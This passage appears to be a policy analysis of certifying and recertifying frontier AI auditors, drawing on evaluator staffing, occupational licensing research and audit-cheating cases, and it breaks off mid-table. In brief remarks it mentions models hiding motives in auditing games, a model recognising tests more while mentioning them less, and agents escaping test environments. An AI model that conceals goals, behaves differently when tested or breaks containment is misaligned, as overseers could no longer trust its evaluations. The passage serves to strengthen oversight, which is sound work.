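The number of willing supervisors could determine the order before any of this evidence is available. If 200 people want to train and supervisors can take only 40, an examination is a fairer way to choose among them than personal contacts. If there are places for everyone, a scheme can let people try the work first. Developers may ultimately decide, because if they refuse to let untested newcomers see their records, trainees will in practice have to pass a test first.

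## What do delay and gatekeeping cost?

Whatever order a certification scheme chooses, it will make some people wait to become auditors and keep others out permanently. There may be fewer auditors, because some candidates fail or don't apply. Auditors may also start later, so that someone who could have done good work in 2027 cannot sign a report until 2029. The range of auditors may narrow if the people who drop out are mostly those without money, connections or a conventional career. These effects can occur separately. A two-year wait that everyone completes only makes auditors start later, while a high fee might hardly change the number of auditors but exclude most graduate students.

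An open door has a cost too, because anyone can then tell the public that a dangerous model is safe.

### How many evaluators are there?

Nobody has counted the people who can audit a frontier system. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted 524 companies in Britain's AI assurance market, but third-party firms make up a relatively small part of it, and probably very few of them test frontier models.

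METR had 20 employees in March 2024, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. Business Insider later reported around 35, as cited in Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, and by October 2026 METR still had fewer than 50. It grew by at most about 43% a year, while nearly everyone in the industry wanted more of the work it does.

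Money does not seem to be the main obstacle, at least for METR. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that it was short of talent rather than funds, although it was advertising salaries of up to $503,000. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, is more positive, describing strong interest from candidates and several excellent hires, some of them from top PhD programmes. METR wrote the report for its donors, so it had a reason to emphasise good news, but the two accounts are compatible because METR could be hiring very good people and still not hiring them fast enough.

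Evaluators' work is growing faster than their staff. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees roughly the same access to its systems as its own risk assessment teams have, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Apollo Research is sending a team of six to OpenAI for four months, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Placing six evaluators in each of the six companies that signed the White House accord would take 36 people, equal to about three-quarters of METR's staff.

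Six people may also be far too few. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," says Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners that regulators place in large banks, but Krell replies that those banks get whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of experience with the process. He expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with the company's documents.

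More evaluators would not solve every problem. Some testers told Axios in July that they were getting days instead of weeks to study a model before its release (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). They often had to share one connection to the model, with a cap on its use, so adding testers would have left each of them with less access. Tests are also becoming expensive. A client asked EquiStamp, an evaluation company, for a harder version of a hacking benchmark, based on serious, unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive said that one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

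### A supply illustration

This example uses invented numbers to show how the length of required training affects the supply of auditors. The scheme begins with 50 certified auditors, each of whom can train two people at a time, so the number of auditors triples with each round of training. If training takes two years, there are 450 auditors after four years. If it takes one year, there are 4,050 after the same period.

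Those totals assume that nobody fails, nobody leaves and suitable applicants never run out. The table relaxes these assumptions one at a time and then all together. When an auditor leaves, colleagues finish training that auditor's trainees.

| Assumption | Auditors after four years, two-year training | Auditors after four years, one-year training |
|---|---|---|
| No limits | 450 | 4,050 |
| 30% of trainees fail | 288 | 1,659 |
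| 20% of certified auditors leave for AI companies each year | 348 | 3,073 |
| Only 100 suitable people start each year | 250 | 450 |
| All three | 135 | 227 |

Halving the training time produces nine times as many auditors with no limits, but less than twice as many with only 100 suitable applicants a year, because most supervisors then have nobody to train. At METR's growth rate, 50 auditors would become about 200 in four years, which is much closer to the bottom row than to the top one.

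In the bottom row, the longer training delays auditors but does not reduce their eventual number. Each year 70 people qualify and 20% of auditors leave, so the profession would level off at 350 under either rule. Cutting departures to 10% would double that to 700. A government that wants many auditors in 2035 should therefore worry more about keeping them than about how long they train, while one that needs them by 2030 should worry about both.

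If the six companies in the accord each needed 30 auditors instead of six, they would need 180 in total. Only the one-year scheme could supply that many after four years. But that is an advantage only if one year is enough to learn the job. If its graduates missed many more faults than those of the two-year scheme, the extra 92 auditors might do more harm than good.

### When is a bad auditor worse than none?

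Suppose, in another invented example, that 40 systems need an audit and 10 have a serious fault. Certified auditors have time for half the systems and find 70% of the faults in them. On average, they find 3.5 faults and wrongly clear 1.5 faulty systems, and nobody audits the other five faulty systems. Now suppose the state lets anyone audit the remaining systems, and these auditors find 20% of the faults. On average, they find one fault and wrongly clear four faulty systems.

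Whether this is an improvement depends on how much more harm a fault does once an auditor has declared the system safe. Suppose it does *h* times as much harm as a fault nobody looked for, and developers fix every fault that auditors find. If the new auditors find a share *d* of faults, letting them in reduces harm only when

*h* < 1 / (1 − *d*)

If *d* is 20%, *h* must be below 1.25. If the newcomers found half of all faults, the limit would rise to 2. The 25 auditors who searched research records for sabotage fully identified 17% of the planted faults, which would put the limit at 1.2. False alarms would lower it further because they take up developers' time.

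There are good reasons to think *h* is above 1. A developer with a clean report may release a model sooner or give it more freedom inside the company, and an insurer may stop asking questions. In California a court may count the audit in the developer's favour. On the other hand, if everyone ignores audits by unknown firms, those audits have little effect, good or bad.

Bad audits have given false comfort in other industries. In 2012 the inspection company TÜV Rheinland audited working conditions at a clothing factory in Rana Plaza, a building in Bangladesh that collapsed the next year, killing more than 1,100 people. Such audits did not examine a building's structure, but a clothing brand that saw only the result could easily have assumed that the factory was safe.

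An unqualified auditor can also do harm by leaking secrets or letting a model escape. Even good organisations have trouble with security. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to its accounts for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they got nothing sensitive. A firm that held a frontier model's weights but had no security staff would be a much easier target.

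### What a fifth year of study did to accountancy

American accountancy offers the best evidence on what happens when an auditing profession raises its entry requirements. In the 1980s, states began to require 150 credit hours of university study for an accounting licence instead of the 120 in a normal bachelor's degree. This usually meant a fifth year of study. Because states adopted the rule at different times and all used the same CPA examination, economists could compare states with and without it.

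Barrios (2022), in *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality*, found that the rule requiring a fifth year of study reduced the number of people entering the profession, and that it deterred strong candidates as well as weak ones. Those who qualified under the rule did no better in the labour market than other accountants, and left public accounting at similar rates. Careers are an imperfect measure of quality, since an accountant can be promoted for pleasing clients, but employers would probably have noticed if the extra year had made people much better at the job.

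The rule also changed who became an accountant. *Occupational Licensing and Minority Participation in Professional Labor Markets* (Sutherland, Uckert and Vetter, 2024) found that it cut the number of minority entrants by about 26%, considerably more than it cut the number of other entrants. A year of tuition and lost wages is a bigger obstacle for someone whose family cannot help financially.

After years of complaints about a shortage of accountants, states are relaxing the 150-hour requirement. In January 2025 Ohio became the first to pass a law letting people who pass the examination qualify with a bachelor's degree and two years of experience, instead of 150 credit hours and one year of experience. More than 20 states had passed similar laws by the end of 2025, and the national bodies for accountants and for state accountancy boards added the new route to their model law. It is too soon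 to know whether the change has attracted more people or affected the quality of audits.

All of these states kept the examination but let candidates replace the fifth year of study with a year of paid work. The new route may take just as long, but candidates earn a salary during the last year instead of paying tuition.

For AI auditing, this is evidence against requiring extra years of study, or a particular degree, on the assumption that more is better. We can infer little from it about practical examinations, because the rule required study without testing what anyone had learned. It also suggests some caution about compulsory supervised practice, since a scheme that required two years, a length chosen for appearance, could repeat accountancy's mistake, although trainees would at least be earning money and doing useful work.

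### Licensing in other occupations

Most economists who have studied occupational licensing, in fields from dentistry to floristry, are unimpressed by it. A 2015 White House review found that stricter licensing was associated with higher prices in 9 of 11 studies, but with better quality in only 2 of 12. Kleiner, Marier and colleagues found in 2016 that when states restricted what nurse practitioners could do without a doctor, a routine child check-up cost 3–16% more, while infant deaths and malpractice premiums did not change.

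*A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2023) estimates that licensing caused a net loss of about 12% of the value that workers and customers got from occupations that some states license and others do not. Customers seemed to value licensed workers more, which offset about 80% of the higher prices. The loss therefore fell mostly on workers, who spent time and money on training that higher wages only partly made up for.

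Some studies find clear benefits of licensing. Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020) found that American licensing laws for midwives from 1900 to 1940 reduced deaths among mothers by roughly 7%. Many midwives then had no formal training, and a few basic precautions could save a life. Licensing probably does most good when practitioners vary widely in skill and some lack knowledge that is easy to teach. AI auditing is in a similar state now, though the basic precautions are less settled.

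What an examination covers can also affect conduct. In 2010 the qualifying examination for American investment advisers began to give less space to rules and ethics and more to technical material. *Can Ethics Be Taught?* (Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter, 2020) compared advisers at the same firm in the same place and year, and found that those who had taken the version with more ethics were about a quarter less likely to commit misconduct. A written examination seems to have changed how people behaved years later, which is a good reason not to fill an AI auditing examination entirely with technical questions.

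The general findings may understate the case for testing AI auditors. Someone who hires a bad decorator can see the result and warn the neighbours. But a developer may welcome a lenient AI auditor, and the people later harmed by the developer's model had no say in the choice. The market is much less likely to drive out bad workers when their customers don't suffer from the bad work. The findings on prices and the number of workers should still apply fairly well, because they depend on supply, and few occupations have as small a supply of workers as this one.

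### Who would hold the gate?

In 1979 the economist Hayne Leland showed that a minimum standard can help a market where buyers cannot judge quality, but that a profession allowed to set its own standard is likely to set it too high. Members who have already passed the test lose nothing when it gets harder, and they gain from having fewer competitors.

North Carolina's dental board, most of whose members were practising dentists, sent letters ordering non-dentists, who charged less, to stop whitening teeth. In 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled that a board controlled by people in the business it regulates is not immune from competition law unless the state actively supervises it.

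An earlier version of California's SB 813 would have created a seven-member standards commission with no seat for an AI auditor. Two members would have come from AI businesses, and the others would have represented the Board of Accountancy, academia, civil society, workers and the attorney general (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026). Legislators dropped the commission in August. It is just as likely that existing auditors would have too much influence over the standards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al.), which proposes tiered certificates, has authors from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, all of which would be well placed to write the first test and pass it. The paper also proposes a separate body to oversee auditors, with the government giving final approval to its standards, which would offer some protection.

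Industries sometimes set up good inspection bodies themselves. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes how more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect steam boilers after one exploded at a German brewery in 1865. It became the first of the country's TÜV inspection bodies. The association also insured boilers, so it had a reason to want competent inspectors. An AI auditing scheme could give seats on its governing body to insurers and to customers who rely on audits. They would lose money if the test for auditors were too easy, and pay more for audits if it were needlessly hard.

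### The objection that it is too early

The Business Software Alliance (2026), an industry group, made the strongest recent statement of this objection in a letter to SB 813's author on 25 August. The group argues that methods of auditing AI still vary with the system, the risk and the purpose, so a state that designates auditors now may favour particular methods before anyone knows which are best. California had not yet decided which uses of AI needed an outside audit. The group would prefer companies to assess their own high-risk systems, and to rely on international standards where outside checks are necessary.

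The group also complains in its letter that SB 813 requires too little of auditors, since an applicant need not show minimum experience, a record of similar audits, accreditation under a recognised scheme, or independent validation of its methods. A state title impresses customers and courts, so the group thinks California should not award one until it can make sure the auditors who hold it are qualified.

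Someone could reasonably hold both complaints, though they sound contradictory. They could think the state should wait until someone can say what a good auditor is, and that if it will not wait, it should at least ask for proof. But a new organisation cannot get a record without clients, so the proof the group suggests would suit large accounting firms, including EY, a member of the group. Companies that would rather assess themselves also have an interest in waiting. OpenAI, another member, endorsed the bill on the day Newsom signed it, according to CNBC, so the letter does not represent every member's view.

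An examination written now could make current evaluation practices compulsory while the methods are still unsettled. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that people have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively, and that evaluations become less accurate as systems become more complex. The UK government thought it might be too early to set up a regulated professional body. It also warned that certifying audit methods could suggest a consensus that does not exist and make the methods harder to change.

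This argument counts more against a detailed written syllabus than against a practical test. An examiner who plants a fault in a model does not have to know the best way to find it, and a candidate can use a new method. The argument also favours a voluntary certificate over a licence. Employers can ignore a certificate that turns out to test the wrong things, but a licence with the same flaw would keep good people out until lawmakers changed it.

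Waiting also delays learning what works. In 2024 Anthropic argued, in a passage the Assembly committee quotes, that the way to learn what a testing regime should look like is to build a prototype and see what happens. By June 2026 it wanted mandatory testing by qualified third parties. A pilot examination with no legal force would allow similar learning at little risk.

### Academics, journalists and affected communities

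Some of the most influential audits came from people who would never have applied for a certificate. In 2016 reporters at ProPublica found that COMPAS, a program for predicting whether defendants would reoffend, rated Black defendants as riskier than comparable white ones. In 2020 ordinary Twitter users noticed that the site's photo-cropping tool favoured white faces, which Twitter later confirmed. The COMPAS analysis started a long argument about statistics, in which the program's maker and some criminologists rejected the reporters' method. The argument was worth having, but it would not have happened if the reporters had needed permission from a licensing board, which might well have sided with their critics.

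In *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini studied algorithm auditing as it was before ChatGPT. They listed 438 people and 189 organisations involved, surveyed 152 people and interviewed ten leaders in the field. Much of the work dealt with discrimination rather than with models that break into computers. They recommended compulsory independent audits, with direct participation by the people most likely to be harmed. They were more tentative about restricting who can audit, recommending formal evaluation of auditors and, "potentially", accreditation. But they also argued that without standards, a company's claim that its product has been audited is hard to check and may make matters worse.

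A tenant who knows how a screening program treats people like her has knowledge that a certified auditor may lack and that an exam on containment wouldn't test. The simplest solution is to let anyone test a product they can lawfully use and publish what they find, and to let auditors include people like her on their teams. People would need a certificate only to access a company's secrets or to sign a conclusion that the law relies on.

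### The gate that already exists

Developers already decide who can audit frontier AI systems, so the field is not really open to everyone even without certification. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic says outside evaluators need expertise (including the ability to tell when an evaluation is failing), independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. These conditions are sensible, but Anthropic judges who meets them.

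Employers also screen applicants. METR uses some combination of coding tests, take-home work, interviews and a trial that typically lasts about two days. The trial is roughly as long as the practical examination sketched earlier and may well be a good test, but only METR sees the result. An applicant who does very well and then takes a job elsewhere leaves without a credential.

A public examination could therefore open auditing to more people. A capable researcher unknown to developers could prove their skill by passing, and a company could no longer exclude a critic who had passed by claiming they lacked skill. It could still cite security or give no reason. The benefit would be much larger if developers had to accept any certified auditor, or if the state assigned auditors, as California's panel suggested.

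### Making the gate cheaper

**Provisional certificates** reduce delay most directly. In the last row of the supply illustration, the two-year scheme has 135 certified auditors after four years, compared with 227 for the one-year scheme. The two-year scheme also has about 63 people halfway through their training. If they could do limited work on a provisional certificate, 198 people would be available, which would close most of the gap. This works only if the limits are enforced. A short-staffed firm will be tempted to let provisional auditors do everything and have someone senior sign at the end, so the certificate should state what its holder may do.

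Anthropic's three levels of access work in a similar way. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, is at the lowest level. It is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic told Reuters that it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after that review. Starting an unproven auditor with a narrow job and expanding from there is a good approach, but the test would be fairer if someone other than the audited company decided whether the auditor moves up.

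**Recognising other credentials** would save experienced people from proving the same thing twice. The UK government wants its future scheme to take account of qualifications in cybersecurity, data science, internal auditing and privacy. An experienced information systems auditor could skip an exam paper on sampling records, but should still have to find a planted fault. A scheme should give less credit for certificates in AI assurance. In 2025 the government found their quality hard to judge, and no UKAS-accredited organisation issued any of them.

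The scheme could check whether an exemption is safe by asking some exempt candidates to take the paper anyway, without counting the result. If nearly all of them pass, the exemption saves time at little risk. If a third fail, the credential that exempted them does not cover the subject as well as its title suggests.

Fee waivers would be cheap compared with what donors already spend. If a practical examination cost $3,000 per candidate, which is a guess, waiving the fee for 200 people would cost $600,000, less than 1% of the $71 million that METR raised in six months. But a waiver would not replace the wages candidates lose during two days of examination and several weeks of preparation, which may be far more than the fee. METR pays applicants for work tests and trials and covers their travel, and a certification scheme could do the same for people with low incomes. Publishing old cases with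 worked answers would also help those who cannot afford a preparation course.

Small firms face similar costs. The British roadmap cites a 2021 survey about the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products. The survey found that certification took six months to a year on average and that many firms gave up because of the expense. If an AI auditing scheme took a year to approve each firm, the methods it checked would be a year old by the time of approval, and only large firms could afford to wait.

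Requiring certificates for only the riskiest work would probably do the most to limit the harm from delay and gatekeeping. A scheme could let anyone test public models and require a certificate only to handle unreleased weights, run agents that can reach real systems, or lead a legally required audit. The examination would then be small enough for a few dozen experts to run, and the scarce places for supervised practice would go mainly to the people who most need them.

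Companies will try to exploit this approach by describing their work as low-risk. A developer could hire an uncertified firm to run a harmless-looking test of its public chatbot, then advertise the result as an independent safety audit. The scheme would therefore need to regulate how results are described as well as who does the work. Anyone could publish a test, but only a certified lead auditor could call the result a frontier audit. A developer could still reassure people with a confident blog post, but readers would be able to tell an uncertified test from a frontier audit.

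## How often should certified auditors be tested again?

After an auditor qualifies, someone still has to check that their skills are current. Most credentials in AI auditing last two or three years, while models and the methods for testing them change within months. If auditors renew too rarely, people with outdated skills will hold valid certificates, but renewing too often would take up much of the working time in a field with very few auditors.

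### What lasts and what dates

Auditors can rely for decades on what they know about weighing evidence, staying independent of clients, interpreting small samples and writing reports, but their knowledge of models' behaviour, audit tools, attack methods and the law can be wrong within a year.

Late in 2025, for example, an auditor might have measured a Claude model's awareness of tests by counting how often it mentioned being tested. Claude Opus 4.6, which came out a few months later, mentioned tests less often than its predecessor but recognised them more often, so an auditor using the same count would have wrongly concluded that it was less aware of them.

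In July 2025, Anthropic's agent usually failed to solve the Marks auditing game, so an auditor who first used AI agents then would have learned not to expect much of them. If that auditor still searched records entirely by hand in late 2026, they would probably miss faults that an agent could have found.

The law changed just as quickly. At the end of 2025, no American state required large developers to have annual independent audits. Illinois has since passed a law that requires them from 2028, so an auditor who last studied the law at the end of 2025 would give a large developer outdated advice.

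Auditors can remember what they learned and still reach wrong conclusions when its assumptions no longer hold. For example, an auditor could know the formula for interpreting clean runs perfectly but wrongly apply it to runs in which agents had used one another's messages. A repeat examination should therefore test old subjects in new settings.

A simple calculation shows how long a certificate might stay accurate. An auditor who learns nothing new keeps all *L* marks for lasting knowledge, but loses half of the *D* marks for dating knowledge every *h* years. After *t* years, the expected mark is:

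*L* + *D* × 0.5^(*t*/*h*)

If 60% of the marks are for lasting knowledge and the cut score is 65, the auditor falls below it after this long:

| Mark when certified | Half-life of one year | Half-life of two years | Half-life of three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 3 months | 7 months | 10 months |
| 80 | 11 months | 22 months | 33 months |
| 90 | 21 months | 41 months | 62 months |

Even with a half-life of three years, someone who scored 80 would fall below the standard before a three-year certificate expired. Nobody has measured the half-life, but a certification body could estimate it by giving this year's exam to volunteers who passed last year's. Auditors who work on frontier systems keep learning, so their marks should fall more slowly than those in the table. Marks may fall closer to the table's rate for auditors who have moved into management.

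### How auditors renew their credentials now

None of the main credentials requires every holder to repeat a full examination. To keep the AAIA certificate, auditors need ten hours of AI education each year, according to ISACA's *How do I maintain my AAIA?*. They must also keep the audit credential that qualified them for it. ISACA checks the records of a random sample of holders.

ISACA's *Continuing Professional Education (CPE) Policy* (2026) counts 50 minutes as an hour, so the three-year total is 25 actual hours. It also credits speakers with five times the length of a new presentation, so an auditor can meet the year's requirement with one new two-hour talk on a relevant subject. Holders who lose the certificate for breaking these rules must pass the examination again.

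The certificate can also be out of date from the start. ISACA gives candidates five years to apply after they pass the exam, so someone who passes in December 2026 might not become certified until late 2031.

PECB asks lead auditors for 90 hours of activity every three years. Private study and conferences count as well as audits, and an auditor can leave most of the hours until the third year. IAPP (2025), an association for privacy and AI governance professionals, lets holders of its governance credential choose between education and a retest. BABL AI, a company that audits algorithms, sets the shortest cycle in its *AI & Algorithm Auditor Certificate Program Handbook* (2024). Its courses concentrate on broad frameworks because the details change quickly.

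| Credential | Renewal period | What the holder must do | Is there another examination? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISACA AAIA | Three years, with a yearly minimum | 30 hours of education in AI | Only after losing the certificate |
| PECB ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Auditor | Three years | 90 hours of audits, training, study or similar activities | No |
| IAPP AI Governance Professional | Two years | 20 hours of education, or a retest | If the holder prefers it |
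| BABL AI Certified AI & Algorithm Auditor | One year | A short refresher examination, continuing education, or both | Possibly |

### Four ways to keep auditors current

Counting hours is the cheapest method, but it measures time spent rather than what auditors learned. The alternatives provide better evidence of learning.

| Method | What it shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of education | The auditor spent time on the subject | The auditor may have learned nothing |
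| A repeat examination every few years | The auditor met the current standard on one day | Skills can become outdated between examinations |
| Short, frequent assessments | The auditor is keeping up with new facts | Short questions cannot test a long investigation |
| Review of recent audits | The auditor does good work in practice | Reviewers need time and access to confidential files |

In Britain, security testers who want to keep a professional title need a current technical certificate, which they must renew every three years, according to CREST (2025), a body that certifies them.

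The aerospace industry comes closer to reviewing auditors' real work. IAQG's *Ongoing Authentication* describes how the industry's quality group replaced a three-year cycle with continuing checks on the people who audit aerospace suppliers. These auditors must complete a minimum number of audit days and hours of education each year. IAQG also monitors data on their audits, and those who perform poorly can lose their status. The parallel with AI auditing is limited because aerospace auditors all work to the same published standards, which makes their results easier to compare.

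For AI auditors, a reviewer would probably have to read whole files. If 200 auditors each submitted two files a year and each file took two days to review, the reviews would take 800 days of expert time a year, or roughly four people working full-time. Reviewing a random quarter of the auditors each year would take one person.

### What happened when doctors had to recertify

American internists, who specialise in adult medicine, once received certificates for life. Their board offered voluntary recertification, but fewer than 10% of eligible doctors took it up, according to Peri and Eisenberg's *Review of Mandatory Maintenance of Certification in the USA* (2025). The board then required newly certified doctors to renew every ten years, while doctors who were already certified kept their lifelong certificates, which gave researchers two groups to compare.

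*Association between imposition of a Maintenance of Certification requirement* (2014) compared 956 internists certified in 1991, who had to renew their certification, with 974 certified in 1989, who did not. Preventable hospital admissions among both groups' patients rose from about 37 to about 61 per thousand a year. The requirement made no detectable difference to this rise, and the margin of error rules out a reduction of more than about two admissions per thousand. But annual costs per patient grew by $167 less among the doctors who had to renew.

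In *Association between physician time-unlimited vs time-limited internal medicine board certification*, Hayes, Jackson and colleagues studied 105 internists at four medical centres for American veterans. Patients did equally well on ten measures, including blood pressure control, whether their doctors' certificates expired or lasted for life. Only 34 of the doctors had lifelong certificates, so the study could have missed modest differences.

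In 2000, anaesthetists' certificates became valid for only ten years, and the rate at which medical boards disciplined anaesthetists did not change significantly. However, boards disciplined those who failed to renew on time more than four times as often as those who did. Renewal seems better at identifying doctors who may have problems than at preventing those problems.

Many doctors resented the arrangement. After the internists' board expanded its requirements in 2014, petitions against them gathered more than 22,000 signatures. Peri and Eisenberg estimated that the requirements cost a specialist an average of about $23,000 over ten years, mostly in the value of the doctor's time. Critics said the examination encouraged cramming and banned the reference works that good doctors use. The second complaint would apply equally to an AI auditing examination that banned AI throughout.

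### From one big examination to many small ones

*Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* (Rottman, Caddick and colleagues, 2023) explains that American specialty boards have moved from examinations every six to ten years to frequent assessments, which are meant to teach doctors as well as judge them. All 24 boards now offer these assessments, according to the American Board of Anesthesiology (2026).

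In 2016, that board replaced its ten-yearly examination with 120 short online questions a year. The board has reported on two years of answers from more than 25,000 anaesthetists, over 94% of whom completed all their questions each year. They spent less than 30 seconds per question on average, or under an hour a year, not counting any further reading. When questions were repeated, typically about ten months later, the share of correct answers rose from 68% to 76%. This suggests that the doctors remembered what they had learned, though they may have learned some of it at work. The board's staff helped write the study, which measured knowledge but not patients' health.

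Internists can choose a similar system, with 30 questions every three months and a decision on their competence every five years. *Longitudinal Knowledge Assessment as a driver for learning* (Gray, Qian and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,015 endocrinologists who used it. About 95% said they had learned something while answering, and 54% said they had changed how they treated patients or planned to. Feedback prompted 77% of the lowest-scoring quarter to study further, compared with 60% of the highest-scoring quarter. The doctors reported these effects themselves, and six of the seven researchers work for the board. The researchers also cite studies linking higher scores on renewal tests to better care, but this may be because better doctors score higher.

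The evidence from medicine therefore weakly supports compulsory renewal, and gives somewhat better support for using frequent questions to teach. AI auditors could gain more than doctors from either, because more of their knowledge goes out of date. But writing 120 good questions costs about as much for 200 auditors as for 25,000 anaesthetists, so the cost per person would be over 100 times higher. The anaesthetists' board also has more than 700 volunteers to help with its examinations and other work, which is probably more people than an AI auditing scheme would certify in its first few years. It might be more realistic for such a scheme to ask ten questions a quarter, all on recent changes.

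### When auditors cheat

In June 2022 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, fined the accounting firm EY $100 million, its largest penalty against an audit firm at the time. Between 2017 and 2021, 49 of EY's American audit staff had sent or received answers to ethics examinations for accountants. Hundreds more had cheated on tests in continuing education courses. Many said they cheated because they were too busy or had failed repeatedly. EY also misled the SEC during the investigation by indicating that it had no current problem with cheating.

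KPMG's Dutch firm had a similar scandal. In April 2024 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States, fined it $25 million, also a record for that regulator. Hundreds of staff, including partners and senior leaders, had shared answers to compulsory training tests over about five years, and the firm had given investigators false information. The regulator also fined the firm's former head of assurance $150,000 and permanently barred him from working for the audit firms it oversees.

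Both penalties were for misleading regulators as well as for cheating, so their size does not show how severely cheating alone would be punished. But the cases are strong evidence against relying on unsupervised tests, even for people whose profession depends on honesty. An AI auditor could cheat by pasting the question into a model, without needing colleagues to supply the answers as the accountants did.

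The internists' board avoids part of this problem by letting doctors use any resource, including AI tools, except another person. A pass then shows what the doctor can do with those tools. An AI auditing scheme could allow the same resources for its quarterly questions and treat the questions mainly as teaching. It could also call in 10% of auditors at random each year for a supervised version. If their marks were much lower under supervision, the unsupervised results should count for little.

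### How AI tools change the auditor's job

Security testers already use AI routinely. Professional Security reports a CREST survey in which 76% of cybersecurity providers had increased their use of AI over the past year, and 69% used it in their daily work for clients. In July 2026 CREST launched an accreditation for firms that test systems with AI, but the accreditation does not assess individual testers.

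People who audit AI systems will have less need to remember a testing tool's commands, draft the routine parts of a report or write scripts that search logs. They still need to read some raw transcripts, which is how Sam Bowman caught saboteurs that an agent's summary had missed.

Auditors also need to measure what an AI tool misses. One method is to hide 20 known incidents among the records. If the tool finds 16 of them, its detection rate is about 80%, with a 95% range from 58% to 92%. If it also finds 40 real incidents, the true total is probably about 50, but could be from 44 to 68. This estimate assumes that the hidden incidents are as hard to find as the real ones. The method also would not reveal that a whole set of transcripts was missing, which is how Anthropic overlooked its fourth incident.

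Using a model to investigate related models, as METR did at OpenAI, is harder because the investigating model may share their faults. A second model can help estimate how many incidents were missed. Suppose one model finds 30 incidents, another finds 24, and 18 appear on both lists. If the models miss incidents independently, the estimated total is 30 × 24 / 18 = 40. Together they found 36, so about four remain.

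Two models from the same family might instead agree on 22 incidents because they overlook the same things. The same formula would then give a total of about 33, even if the true total is 40. The models would have found 32 between them, so the search would look almost complete. An auditor needs to recognise this and bring in a model from another developer, although the audited company may not want a rival's model to read its records.

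### Should a new tool trigger a new test?

IAQG can require its auditors to take training or an examination when a standard changes, and sets a deadline for each. An AI auditing scheme could do the same without waiting for the next renewal date. But if auditors had to take a test for every new model or tool, they would be taking tests all year.

Retesting auditors makes sense when a change could make their usual practice dangerous or lead them to a wrong conclusion. Examples would include agents that can break out of a commonly used test environment, or a type of tool that fails in an unfamiliar way, such as the tool that drew false confessions from the *AuditBench* models. A faster version of a familiar agent or a new menu in a testing program would not justify a new test.

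It is often better to test the tool first. A certification body could run a new agent on its secret collection of faulty and clean models and tell all its auditors how often the agent missed faults or raised false alarms. Auditors would then only need to show that they can use those figures and recognise when they do not apply. If a change affects containment, the scheme could stop auditors from starting agents until they pass a short practical test, but still let them examine records and interview staff.

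## Does testing individuals make audits more reliable?

Bad AI audits have at least three causes besides auditors' lack of skill, which is the problem that testing auditors is meant to fix.

| Cause of a bad audit | Example | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor could not recognise the fault | Twenty-five auditors of research records fully identified only 17% of the planted faults | Examinations, training, better tools |
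| The auditor lacked access | In the Marks auditing game, the team that could only send prompts did not find the hidden motive | Rights to see models, records and staff |
| The auditor had a reason to stay silent | METR's staff knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again | Having someone other than the client choose and pay the auditor |
| The auditor's organisation had poor quality control | Anthropic and Irregular misunderstood each other and left an internet connection open | Accreditation and inspection of firms |

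An examination mainly addresses the first cause. Ethics questions may also make auditors slightly more willing to speak up, as they seem to have done for investment advisers, but no examination gives an auditor access to a company's records.

Auditors sometimes lack information partly by choice. The nonprofit Alignment Research Center once tested Anthropic's models but told the company little about its approach, to stay impartial. According to Semafor's *New group aims to professionalize AI auditing*, Anthropic realised from the results that disclosing more in advance would have helped the testers find worrying behaviour.

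How much an examination can achieve depends on which cause is worst. Suppose a serious fault reaches an audit report only if the auditor has the necessary access, recognises the fault, is willing to report it, and works for an organisation that does not lose or spoil the finding. If these four things are independent, the chance that the fault reaches the report is the product of their probabilities:

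| | Access | Recognition | Willingness | Quality control | Faults reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unskilled auditors | 80% | 20% | 70% | 90% | 10% |
| Compromised auditors | 80% | 80% | 20% | 90% | 12% |

Among the unskilled auditors, an examination that doubled recognition to 40% would double the share of faults reported, the same gain as making access, willingness and quality control all perfect. Among the compromised auditors, perfect recognition would raise the share only from 12% to 14%, while perfect willingness would raise it to 58%. These numbers are invented, but there is a real example of a market with compromised auditors.

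### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, highly polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Members of each four-person audit team needed degrees in subjects such as chemistry and environmental engineering. The regulator recertified the teams every two years and could withdraw the certificate of an auditor who filed inaccurate reports. But the factories chose and paid their auditors, and both factories and auditors told researchers that a report could cost as little as $200–$300, less than it cost to take the measurements.

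For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the regulator on 473 factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half of the factories for a new arrangement.

| | Usual arrangement | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
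| Who paid | The factory, about $480 on average | A central fund, $900 on average |
| Back-checks | None that affected the auditor | Engineers repeated a random 20% of readings |
| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year, from $700 for the least accurate quarter of auditors to $1,050 for the most accurate half |
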